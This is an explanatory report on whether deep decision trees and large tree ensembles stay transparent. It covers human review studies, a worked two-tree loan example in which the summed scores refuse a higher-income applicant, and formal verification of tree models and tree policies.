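# Do large tree ensembles and deep decision trees stay transparent?

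## What are decision trees and tree ensembles, and what would make one transparent?

A decision tree is a model that makes a prediction by putting each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature of the case, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, with a fixed threshold, and the answer determines which test comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which gives a class, a probability or another number as the output. Software learns the tests and the outputs from past cases. A tree ensemble puts the same case through many trees, often hundreds, and combines their outputs by adding, averaging or voting.

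Many practitioners recommend decision trees where people must understand a model before relying on it, because anyone can follow the tests from the top and see why a case ended where it did. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, write that trees and similar rule-based models "tend to be thought of as explainable and transparent". Whether that holds for a tree with a million leaves, or for a sum of a thousand trees, depends on what "transparent" means, and writers have used the word in several senses.

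### Boxes, depth and sums

The tests in a tree divide the input space, the set of all possible inputs, into regions that do not overlap and leave no gaps. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, define a tree as such a partition into regions X₁ to Xₖ, with one output value for each. The prediction t(x) is the value for the region containing x. Since each test concerns a single feature, each region is a box, a range of values for each feature, such as "income at least 3 and debt below 2". In XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles, each test separates values at or above the threshold from values below it (*What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?*, 2026).

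The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests between the top and a leaf. Each level of tests at most doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves: 8 at depth 3, 1,024 at depth 10, and more than a million at depth 20. But an input to the tree of depth 20 goes through at most 20 tests. Much of the disagreement about whether deep trees are transparent comes from considering only the number of leaves or only the number of tests per input.

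This report mainly discusses two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and boosted trees. A random forest grows each tree independently on its own random sample of the training data and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each test. This randomness makes the trees differ, and their errors partly cancel when they vote. Boosted trees are grown in sequence, and each new tree corrects the combined prediction of the earlier ones. In XGBoost, a program for boosting trees, a tree stops growing at a preset maximum depth, according to *LinXGBoost* (2017), a paper on an extension of the program. Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016) gives every leaf a numerical score and defines the prediction as the sum of one leaf score from each tree. It also adds a penalty on complexity during training to keep the individual trees simple.

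Despite the different training, the finished models have the same shape. For an ensemble of B trees,

f(x) = t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_B(x).

A last step turns this score into a decision. A random forest divides the sum by B to get an average. A boosted classifier with several classes keeps one sum per class and passes them through the softmax function, which converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Neither step changes the order of the classes, so the decision is the class with the largest sum. With only two classes, a single sum and a cut-off are enough.

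### Two trees that decide on a loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, with an ensemble of two trees. Tree 1 first tests whether income is below 3, and Tree 2 first tests whether income is 4 or more. In each tree, one result leads to a leaf and the other to a test on debt, so both trees have depth 2 and three leaves.

| Tree | Box of the leaf | Output |
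|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | income below 3, any debt | −1 |
| Tree 1 | income 3 or more, debt below 2 | +2 |
| Tree 1 | income 3 or more, debt 2 or more | −3 |
| Tree 2 | income 4 or more, any debt | +1 |
| Tree 2 | income below 4, debt below 3 | +2 |
| Tree 2 | income below 4, debt 3 or more | −2 |

The lender approves a loan if the sum of the two trees' outputs is positive. Applicant A has an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5. Tree 1 outputs −1 because the income is below 3. Tree 2 outputs +2 because the income is below 4 and the debt is below 3. The sum is +1, so A gets the loan.

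Applicant B has the same debt, 2.5, and a higher income, 3.5. In Tree 1, B now reaches the debt test, where a debt of 2 or more gives −3. Tree 2 gives +2, as it did for A. The sum is −1, so the lender turns B down.

So B earns more than A and owes the same, but is refused a loan, which few lenders would want from their model. Each tree alone would give A and B the same decision. Tree 1 refuses both, with −1 and −3, and Tree 2 approves both, with +2 each. But the sums are +1 for A and −1 for B, so the two trees together approve A and refuse B. A careful reader could still trace the trouble to Tree 1, where the output drops from −1 to −3 as income passes 3 for anyone with a debt of 2 or more. That takes about a minute with only six leaves to read.

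### Where the reputation comes from

Leo Breiman, the Berkeley statistician who co-developed the tree-growing method CART (1984) and later invented random forests, gave trees and forests grades that people still quote. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+" and that forests "rate an F". For prediction, he gave single trees a B and forests an A+.

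Breiman had good evidence for the prediction grades. The forest made fewer test errors than a single tree on all ten data sets, sometimes by a lot (3.4% against 12.4% in recognising letters) and sometimes by very little (24.2% against 25.3% in predicting diabetes). He had much less evidence for the interpretability grades. He supported the single tree's A+ with a story from a study of delays in criminal trials. He had grown a large tree from Colorado court records and explained it to a gathering of judges. One of its tests singled out District N, where cases took longer, and afterwards Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. The judge understood that test because he knew the district, but nothing in the story suggests that anyone there understood the whole tree. For the forest's F, Breiman argued that tracing a vote of 100 trees back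 through the "tangled web" behind it would be a Herculean task. He did not measure how well people understood the model in either case.

He also didn't think the F should put anyone off. He thought the aim was accurate information, which one could get from a forest without reading it. He scrambled the values of one feature and counted how many more mistakes the forest made. On records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression. The scrambling picked out two features, which turned out to be near-substitutes for each other. A doctor can learn from this which measurements matter on average, but the lender could not have used it to learn about applicant B in particular.

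Bruce Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's essay, built credit scores at Fair, Isaac, where clients insisted on models they could interpret and some models had to wait for lawyers and regulators to approve them. Breiman had given trees his top mark for interpretability, an A+, without limiting their size. Hoadley gave an A++ to a "shallow-to-medium tree" whose leaves held simple points tables. His company's more sophisticated products had 10 to 20 such leaves.

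Size is central to the other source that people cite for the transparency of trees, Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). Rudin argues against deploying a black box and then building a second model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, or the first would be unnecessary, so some of its explanations are wrong. She wants models that are interpretable in themselves. She gives no single definition of interpretability, but for tabular data she often equates it with sparsity, reasoning that people can hold about seven things in mind at once, give or take two.

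This is a narrower endorsement of trees than readers sometimes take it to be. Rudin counts decision trees among the logical models she favours, and she places boosted trees and random forests with deep neural networks among the "more complex classifiers". She also faults the standard tree-growing methods, CART and C4.5, which add tests one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. Her remedy is to search for the tree that minimises

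(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ set to 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) objects that Breiman confused CART with decision trees in general when he assigned the grades in his essay, since better search now finds small trees that predict well. Her argument is about simple models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, so it doesn't cover large trees.

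Researchers have not agreed on how transparent tree ensembles are. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) lists them as uninterpretable, alongside neural networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who build software to prove properties of ensembles, write that people consider them "less opaque" than other machine-learning models. Both descriptions are defensible, since Guidotti and colleagues are asking what a person can understand, while Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani work on what a program can prove.

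### Three meanings of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers called models interpretable without saying in what sense, and he distinguished three senses. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for instance whether one can prove that the procedure will arrive at a single solution.

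Lipton noted that trees complicate simulatability because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. He suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A tree of depth 20 can be far too large to simulate as a whole, even though each prediction takes at most 20 tests. A large ensemble is hard to simulate in both senses, since a single prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 6 can take 6,000 tests and then a sum of 1,000 terms. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) accepts this point and treats capping depth as the way to make ordinary decision trees simulatable.

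Decomposability holds up better as a model grows. A test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" means the same in a tree of four leaves as in a forest of a thousand trees, provided the reader understands the features. The Colorado judge understood a part of the tree in this sense. The leaves of boosted trees are harder to interpret on their own. The +2 that applicants A and B both get from Tree 2 is a contribution to a total, and whether it leads to a loan depends on Tree 1. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests Lipton's senses, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That seems too strong, because a person can easily work through a four-leaf tree on anonymised features without knowing what its tests are about.

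Trees look weakest in training, because a small change in the data can produce a different tree. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the data and grew a tree again, he could get a quite different one with almost the same test error. Rudin counts this as a strength, because an expert can choose the most readable of many equally accurate trees. Either way, the person who has to approve a model is reviewing one finished model and needs to ask how it behaves.

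### The tests used from here on

Three such questions organise the rest of the discussion, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

The first test is human review, in which a person reads the model and judges whether its behaviour is acceptable. In the loan example, a reviewer passes if they notice that a higher income can turn an approval into a rejection. A tree with six leaves is small enough to review this way, and experiments with readers can measure how many leaves would be too many.

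In an exhaustive check, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region. A lender might specify, for example, that raising an applicant's income while the debt stays the same never turns an approval into a refusal. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (specific inputs for which the property fails) or a timeout. Here A and B together are the counterexample. Nobody has to read the model, but someone has to think of the properties, because the verifier checks only the ones it is given. For sums of trees, the proof can also be very hard to compute.

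The third test is whether one can find the reason for a single decision, which matters most to the person the decision affects. Rudin points out that a rule set for refusing credit might contain hundreds of alternative rules, but a refused client needs to see only the one that applied to her. A single tree is similar, since the path to the leaf is the reason. In an ensemble, the reason also has to hold whatever the other trees output. B's refusal happens to have a short reason. With an income of 3 or more and a debt of 2 or more, Tree 1 gives −3, and Tree 2 can add at most +2. To be sure of that, one has to know Tree 2's largest output as well as B's path through it.

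Printing every path that B took would also give a true account of the decision, but for a large ensemble it would be of little use. Sheh and Monteath make the same objection to printing all the weights and activations of a neural network. They also distinguish explanations that justify one decision from those that teach someone how a system behaves in general. B's short reason is of the first kind. It is correct, but B could not learn from it that an applicant with the same debt and a lower income got the loan.

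## How large can a tree or an ensemble grow before people can no longer review it?

To find out why the lender refused applicant B, a reviewer follows B's path, which has at most d tests in a tree of depth d. To approve the whole model, the reviewer must consider every leaf, and there can be as many as 2^d. The table assumes that a reviewer spends ten seconds on each leaf, enough to read a box and its output and judge whether the output makes sense for that box.

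| Depth | Most tests for one decision | Most leaves | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 80 seconds |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | nearly 3 hours |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 364 eight-hour days |

Few real trees reach these maximums. Standard training leaves at least one training case in every leaf, so a full tree of depth 20 needs more than a million cases. Many deep trees are lopsided, with a few long branches and many short ones. The number of leaves is therefore more useful to know than the depth when a tree is deep.

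A thousand trees of depth 6 have up to 64,000 leaves. At ten seconds each that is 178 hours, or about 22 eight-hour days, which a bank could afford for an important model. But the reviewer would then have read each tree on its own, while the model adds them up. The number of ways to pick two leaves from two different trees is

(1,000 × 999 / 2) × 64 × 64 = 2,045,952,000.

At ten seconds per pair of leaves, one person would need about 2,800 working years to check about 2.05 billion pairs. This is an upper limit for checking pairs, because reviewers can skip the many pairs whose boxes don't overlap, since no input can reach both leaves. But each prediction adds up a thousand leaves, so checking pairs would not be a full review.

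### Following one path

Experiments with readers have mostly used small trees and tasks that involve one path. The most detailed study is *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016). They put 98 questions to researchers, staff and students in computing in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people answered the first group of questions and 52 finished the survey. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and reptile, a subject every respondent knew. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and a depth of 2 to 7.

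| Task | What the respondent did | Correct | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a given animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Explain | Mark which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

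Classifying an animal means following one path through the tree, and nearly everyone managed it. The depth of the leaf they had to reach slowed people down most, significantly lengthening the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons for this task. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree had less effect. This supports the usual defence of deep trees, that a reader with one case can ignore the rest of the model. Ten seconds a leaf also seems optimistic, since checking a single statement against a tree of at most 11 leaves took about 16 seconds.

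Readers do worse when the features mean nothing to them. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and kept the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) and a small neural network, all using features with names like "a" and "b". The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 77% of the time for the tree, 64% for logistic regression and 60% for the network. They then had to say what would happen if one feature changed slightly. For the tree, 64% got both questions right, compared with 46% for logistic regression and 36% for the network.

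So about a quarter of these people could not follow a path correctly, although Piltaver's respondents almost always could. The groups differed in training, and animals are easier to think about than letters. Slack and colleagues also set no limit on the depth of their trees. They counted the elementary operations needed for each prediction, and participants' accuracy on the trees fell clearly as the count rose. In their example, a path of 5 tests takes 17 operations and a path of 10 takes 32, or three per test plus two. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, though they could not tell whether the count or the kind of model was the cause. By the same count, a thousand trees of depth 6 need up to 20,000 operations, not including adding their outputs.

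In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) tested decision trees that move a cart to keep a pole upright. Fifteen participants got a tree, a rule list and a neural network, and predicted the action of each in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as easier to understand and use than the network, and were faster with them, even though Silva and colleagues had simplified the network by reducing its weights to zeros and ones. When the participants later saw the full network, they consistently said that they would have given up. Silva and colleagues did not analyse how often participants predicted the right action, and they did not vary the size of the tree. In a similar experiment for *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants each inferred a decision tree's move four times, given the tree and a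 situation from the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

### Reading the whole tree

Approving a model is closer to Piltaver's "discover" task, where respondents had to scan most of the tree to find, for example, the branch with birds that don't fly. The share of correct answers fell to 73%, even though the trees had no more than 11 leaves. Data mining experts answered 89% correctly and students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that basic knowledge of classification trees is not enough for this task.

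In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had business students with no experience of these formats classify cases, check statements against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The last task required considering both models in full. The students did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. As the models grew, the students took longer to answer and were less accurate and less confident.

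The largest tree in these experiments whose size is on record had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) showed it to 46 graduate students who knew machine learning, in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They had built the tree to imitate a random forest trained to predict diabetes risk from 384 features. The students answered questions about the tree and about a much shorter rule list that also imitated the forest, and they did better with the tree. For example, 91% correctly worked out which part of the tree mattered for patients on arthritis medication, against 65% for the rule list. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements, so a reader has to keep in mind that all the earlier conditions failed.

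A second part of the experiment comes even closer to review, because it asked the students about a tree's behavior on every possible input. They looked at a 15-node tree for the cart and pole, whose action in theory shouldn't depend on the cart's position. They had to say whether it did, and most answered correctly.

Reading the diabetes tree also revealed an unexpected problem. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree gave a low risk to those who had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, and suggested that the patients had seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on their risk. A hospital that followed the model could withdraw preventive help from people who need it. The forest had the same pattern, but a ranking of features by their influence did not reveal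 it because none of the diagnoses was among the top 40. This is the best argument for human review in these studies, because a reader with some knowledge of medicine could find the problem by reading a small enough model, without a list of properties to check.

People have little trouble understanding very small models. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read short loan and fraud rules in four formats, and 92% to 100% of answers correctly gave the effect of a stated condition. Preferences varied more. Finance and risk respondents chose a rule that gives only the direction of each effect in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose points-based rules in 72%. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites similar disagreements about trees. Trees beat a hierarchical table in one experiment, but structured text beat both trees and tables in another that tested finding which conditions apply.

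People don't always prefer the smaller model, either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which users found larger models easier to understand on data about labour contracts, and smaller ones easier on data about contact lenses. It also cites a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. A doctor may well distrust a diagnosis based on two measurements. But these are judgements of whether a model is believable, and readers can find a longer rule more believable while making more mistakes with it. Slack and colleagues summarise six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which people took longer to use more complex rule sets, but complexity had no significant effect on accuracy.

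Almost none of these experiments involved ensembles. For *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two experts explored a random forest with a visual tool and answered questions such as which features matter most and how the forest identifies headlamp glass. The study tested the tool's usability, and two people are too few to estimate an error rate. None of these experiments tested whether people could find a fault planted in a forest of hundreds of trees.

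### Depth limits of three, four or six

Researchers who want interpretable trees often cap the depth, which is sensible, but the exact limit is mostly a convention. Guidotti and colleagues set it at 3. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) sets it at 6, citing earlier work on compact trees, and does not test the limit on readers.

As a rough comparison, a tree of depth 3 can have up to 8 leaves, within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. A tree of depth 4 can have 16, as many as the diabetes tree had, and Hoadley's credit products at Fair, Isaac had 10 to 20. A tree of depth 6 can have 64, about six times as many as the largest tree in Piltaver's survey. People may be able to review a tree that size, especially if they know the subject and have a day to do it, but these studies don't show that they can. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so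 that the text stayed legible, and they warned against applying their results to large trees.

A limit on leaves, like Rudin's penalty of λ per leaf, reflects how much a reviewer has to read better than a limit on depth does. When respondents rated how hard 11 trees were to understand, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with the depth.

### Why accurate trees become deep

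The difficulty of reviewing large trees would matter little if 16 leaves were always enough for accurate predictions. Sometimes they are, and Rudin criticizes CART and C4.5 for producing far more conditions than the data require. Some of the depth is better justified, because each test can use only one feature.

Suppose the ideal rule for the lender is to approve whenever income exceeds debt, and that applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of the two between 0 and 10. The boundary is then a diagonal line on a chart of income against debt. An ordinary tree cannot compare income with debt in a single test, so it has to approximate the diagonal with steps. It can cut income into k equal strips and, within each strip, compare debt with the strip's midpoint. That takes 2k leaves and misclassifies 1/(4k) of the applicants. With 5 strips and 10 leaves, the error is 5%. Reducing it to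 1% takes 50 leaves and a depth of 6, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 500 leaves and a depth of 9. With a slanted boundary through three features, the strips become columns, and each tenfold cut in the error takes roughly a hundred times as many leaves.

Each decision in such a tree is still easy to follow. An applicant might learn that she got the loan because her income was between 4.0 and 4.4 and her debt was below 4.2. But a reviewer would have to recognise that 50 such boxes approximate a simple line. An example tree from Slack and colleagues uses only two features, yet one input goes through ten tests.

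Silva and colleagues had a case where the steps were too coarse. Their method first trains a tree whose tests can weigh several features together and give graded answers, then converts it into an ordinary tree with one feature per test. On the cart-and-pole task, the conversion barely lowered the average reward, from 500 to 499.5. On a simulated moon landing, the reward fell from 97.9 to −88. The conversion also replaced the graded answers with yes or no, so the single-feature tests may not account for the whole loss. One could keep the combined tests, but *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* notes that tests on more than two features have no natural visual representation and that researchers consider such trees less interpretable.

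Trees also grow deep when a rule contains alternatives. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a high income and low debt, and also anyone with a guarantor whose own income is high. A tree that starts with the applicant's income has to check the guarantor in two places, once for people with a low income and once for people with a high income and too much debt. It has 7 leaves. Each further two-condition alternative, handled the same way, doubles the number of leaves and adds one. Ten alternatives give a tree of depth 20 with 2,047 leaves, for a rule that fits on ten lines. The tree contains hundreds of copies of the same few checks, and a reviewer who reads it leaf by leaf may not notice that they are copies.

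Using many trees partly avoids this. A boosted model can keep every tree shallow by giving each alternative its own tree and adding their outputs. The reviewer then has to understand how those outputs combine.

### Why reading the trees one by one fails

Suppose a reviewer of the loan example requires only that a higher income never turn an approval into a refusal. The reviewer checks each tree separately, treating a positive output as an approval.

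In Tree 1, everyone with an income below 3 gets −1, a refusal. Everyone else gets +2 or −3, depending on debt. A rise in income can't undo an approval, because nobody below 3 has one. In Tree 2, everyone with an income of 4 or more gets +1, an approval, so a rise past 4 can't harm anyone either. Both trees pass. Their sums are as follows.

| | Income below 3 | Income from 3 to below 4 | Income 4 or more |
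|---|---|---|---|
| Debt below 2 | −1 + 2 = +1 | +2 + 2 = +4 | +2 + 1 = +3 |
| Debt from 2 to below 3 | −1 + 2 = +1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Debt 3 or more | −1 − 2 = −3 | −3 − 2 = −5 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

In the middle row, the model approves applicant A with +1 and refuses applicant B with −1. It also refuses every higher income in that row, so a person with a debt of 2.5 and an income of 50 gets no loan, while a person with the same debt and no income gets one. The reviewer's check missed this because the size of a tree's contribution to the sum matters, as well as its sign. Tree 1 goes from −1 to −3 as income passes 3. Both values look like refusals, but Tree 2's +2 outweighs only the −1.

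A more careful reviewer would check the numbers in each tree. If no tree's output ever falls as income rises, the sum can't fall either, and the requirement holds for the whole ensemble. Tree 1 fails this check. Tree 2 also fails, because its output drops from +2 to +1 at an income of 4 when debt is below 3, but that drop changes no decision in the table. In a boosted ensemble, each tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones, so one should expect drops like this in many trees, most of them harmless or cancelled out by other trees. The reviewer would have a long list of drops and could find the harmful ones only by working out the sums.

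Checking every pair of leaves from two trees is easy when there are only nine pairs, seven of which can occur together. A thousand trees of depth 6 can have up to 2.05 billion pairs of leaves from different trees, and a fault may appear only when three or more trees are combined. Boosted models of depth-one trees are an exception, because each tree tests a single feature and the sum splits into a separate curve for each feature.

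### What tracing a prediction still offers

People who defend large ensembles as transparent can point out that every prediction can still be inspected. Anyone with the model and B's data can recompute B's score and get the same −1. For a thousand trees of depth 6, the tests and the addition would take about two hours by hand at one second a step, and a tiny fraction of a second on a computer.

Being able to trace a tree ensemble's calculation is useful in a dispute. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check that the score was calculated correctly and to argue about how small changes in the client's details would have altered it. A tree ensemble allows both, and the lawyer can find the test where a wrongly entered date of birth sent the case down the wrong branch. The lawyer could also rerun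 a neural network exactly, but its intermediate steps are sums of weighted numbers, while each step in a tree is a statement about the client that the client can confirm or deny, though not every step will have affected the outcome.

The lawyer checks one score, but the lender's problem appears only when two applicants are compared. Traced separately, A's approval and B's refusal are both correct calculations. A lender with thousands of applications could automate the comparison for the cases in its files, but that won't reveal the problem if nobody with a debt between 2 and 3 has applied yet.

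## Can a machine check a deep tree that no person can read?

At ten seconds a leaf, a reviewer would need 364 working days to read a full tree of depth 20. A program can visit the same leaves in well under a second, and visiting each leaf once is enough to prove that a single tree meets many kinds of requirements.

Suppose the lender used only Tree 1 from the loan example and required that nobody with a debt of 2 or more gets a loan. For each leaf, the program checks whether the leaf's box overlaps the region that the requirement covers and, if so, whether the leaf's output meets the requirement. The box "income below 3, any debt" overlaps the region, and its output of −1 is a refusal. The box "income 3 or more, debt below 2" doesn't overlap it, so its output of +2 doesn't matter. The last box lies entirely inside the region, and its output of −3 is also a refusal. Checking these three leaves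 proves that the tree meets the requirement for every possible applicant.

Tree 2 fails the same check at its first leaf, which approves anyone with an income of 4 or more. Any point in the overlap, such as an income of 4 and a debt of 2, is a counterexample.

The check is exhaustive because the boxes cover the whole input space and the output is constant within each box. It doesn't carry over to an ensemble, where the output depends on one leaf from every tree.

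### How far an applicant is from a different decision

The same idea works for local robustness, the property that no small change to a given input changes the decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give an exact method for a single tree. They define the size of a change as the largest change in any one feature, so a change of size 0.5 may move every feature by up to 0.5 at once.

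For each leaf with a different decision, the program works out how far each feature of the input lies outside the leaf's range, counting zero if it lies inside. The largest of these gaps is the distance to the leaf. The smallest distance over all such leaves is the smallest change that can alter the decision:

r* = min over leaves with a different decision of (max over features of the gap).

Tree 1 on its own refuses both A and B. Its only approving leaf requires an income of at least 3 and a debt below 2. Applicant A has an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5, which leaves gaps of 1 and 0.5. The distance is the larger gap, 1, or $10,000. Applicant B has enough income but a gap of 0.5 in debt, so the distance is $5,000. No smaller change to B's figures would get B approved.

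Computing a complete box for every leaf takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Chen and colleagues also give a faster version that takes time proportional to the number of nodes alone. The program moves down the tree and keeps track of one number, the distance so far. Each test narrows the range of only one feature, so the program computes the gap for that feature and keeps the larger of that gap and the distance so far. For applicant A, going to the side with an income of 3 or more brings the distance to 1. The test for a debt below 2 has a gap of 0.5, so the distance stays at 1. If a feature comes up again further down, its range can only get narrower, so its gap never shrinks and the running maximum remains correct.

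The method also works for any box, not only the neighbourhood of one input. For example, the program can let one feature take every possible value and hold the others at the applicant's values. If every leaf that overlaps this box gives the same decision, changing that feature alone could not have changed the applicant's outcome.

### The cost for a million leaves

The full tree of depth 20 has 2,097,151 nodes, about a million of which are leaves. The table assumes 20 features, ten operations per node for the distance calculation, and a computer that does a billion simple operations a second. Slow memory access could make the real computation take several times longer.

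| Check | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does every leaf in a region have an allowed output? | 42 million | 0.04 seconds |
| What is the smallest change that alters one applicant's decision? | 21 million | 0.02 seconds |
| The same for 10,000 applicants | 210 billion | 3.5 minutes |
| Can a higher income ever turn an approval into a refusal? | 11 trillion | 3 hours |

The last check takes much longer because it compares two applicants, who may be in different leaves. The program has to look for an approving leaf and a refusing leaf whose ranges overlap in every feature except income, with the refusing leaf at the higher income. If half the leaves approve and half refuse, there are about 275 billion pairs. One pass over the leaves is enough only when the requirement concerns one applicant at a time. But the three hours it takes is still practical for a model that a bank might use for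 years.

Depth itself hardly affects the work of checking a tree. Every leaf has at least one training case, so a tree grown from 50,000 past loans has at most 50,000 leaves and 99,999 nodes, even at depth 40, where a tree could in theory have a trillion leaves. The size of the training set therefore limits the work of checking. This limit is looser for a tree that imitates another model, because a program can generate any number of training cases for it.

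### When the same tree acts again and again

Many imitating trees are policies, which output an action for a system, take the result as input and then output the next action. A requirement such as "the robot never falls" therefore applies to a long series of outputs.

Suppose a tree with a single test controls a heater. Below 20 degrees the heater runs and the room warms by 2 degrees in the next step. At 20 degrees or more it stays off and the room cools by 1 degree. The room starts somewhere between 19 and 21 degrees and has to stay between 18 and 23. After one step, the room is between 21 and 22 degrees if it started below 20, and between 19 and 20 otherwise. The program now has two ranges to follow, and each may split again at the next step.

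A tree with m leaves allows up to m^T sequences of leaves over T steps. A person could read a 16-leaf tree in a few minutes, but it allows up to about 1.1 trillion sequences over 10 steps and about 10^48 over 40 steps, far too many to check one by one. Many of these sequences cannot occur (for example, a room at 21 degrees can't be at 25 a step later), and a good solver rules out large groups of them together.

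Sometimes one can avoid the sequences altogether. In the range from 19 to 22, a room below 20 goes to between 21 and 22 in one step, and a room at 20 or more goes to between 19 and 21. A room in this range therefore stays in it after any number of steps, so checking two leaves is enough to prove the requirement. Such a region is called an inductive invariant. Someone has to find one, and the obvious candidate may fail. The starting range of 19 to 21 fails because a room at 19.5 goes to 21.5.

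### Proofs about trees that play Pong and balance a pole

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used both approaches on trees that imitate neural networks. Their program, VIPER, starts with a network that performs the task well. In each round, it runs the current tree and records the action the network would take in every situation that comes up. It then trains a new tree with CART, giving more weight to situations where the worst action would be much worse than the best one. This weighting matters because only a few moves in a game lose it. After all the rounds, VIPER picks the best tree. The trees were about ten times smaller than those from an earlier imitation method without the weighting. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks' perfect scores on Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and the cart-and-pole task.

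In the simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and five numbers describe the state: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the tree never loses.

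Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree and the ball's movement as a set of linear equations and inequalities for each of the 40 steps. They then used a solver to check whether any starting state violated the requirement. The solver found one from which the paddle missed the ball. Bastani and colleagues showed that a slightly longer paddle fixes the problem, but this changes the game rather than the tree, and a designer of real equipment may not be able to make such a change.

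They proved less about the cart and pole. Under a linear approximation of the physics, the pole stays up for the first ten steps if all four measurements start within 0.05 of zero. In the usual simulation a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers a fifth of a second. They also computed a region around the upright position from which the system always settles at its goal. They did this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling until the system reaches the goal. This result has no time limit, but it also relies on an approximation of the physics.

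On the full Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues verified robustness, which concerns the tree's output at one moment. They could not prove that the tree never loses, because they had no equations for the game. Any proof about a policy's behavior over time needs an accurate model of the system as well as the tree. Even so, they report that verification scaled to problems orders of magnitude larger than methods for neural networks could handle.

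### Trees from formal models

Engineers can also compute a controller from a formal model of a system, without any learning. The model, a Markov decision process, lists the system's states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. The controller is a table that gives an action for every state and may have hundreds of thousands of rows. The program dtControl turns this table into a decision tree that reproduces the controller exactly.

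These trees can still be enormous. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that accepts a small loss, ε. If the best possible controller succeeds with probability 0.95 and ε is 0.01, the tree must succeed with probability at least 0.94.

The program first removes states from the table where the choice of action matters little or not at all. These are states that the controller never reaches, states where every action is equally good, states that lead to the same later state whatever the controller does, and states where even the worst play from then on would lose at most ε. It then grows a tree from the remaining rows, tries to replace tests near the bottom with single leaves, and keeps the replacements that leave the total loss within ε.

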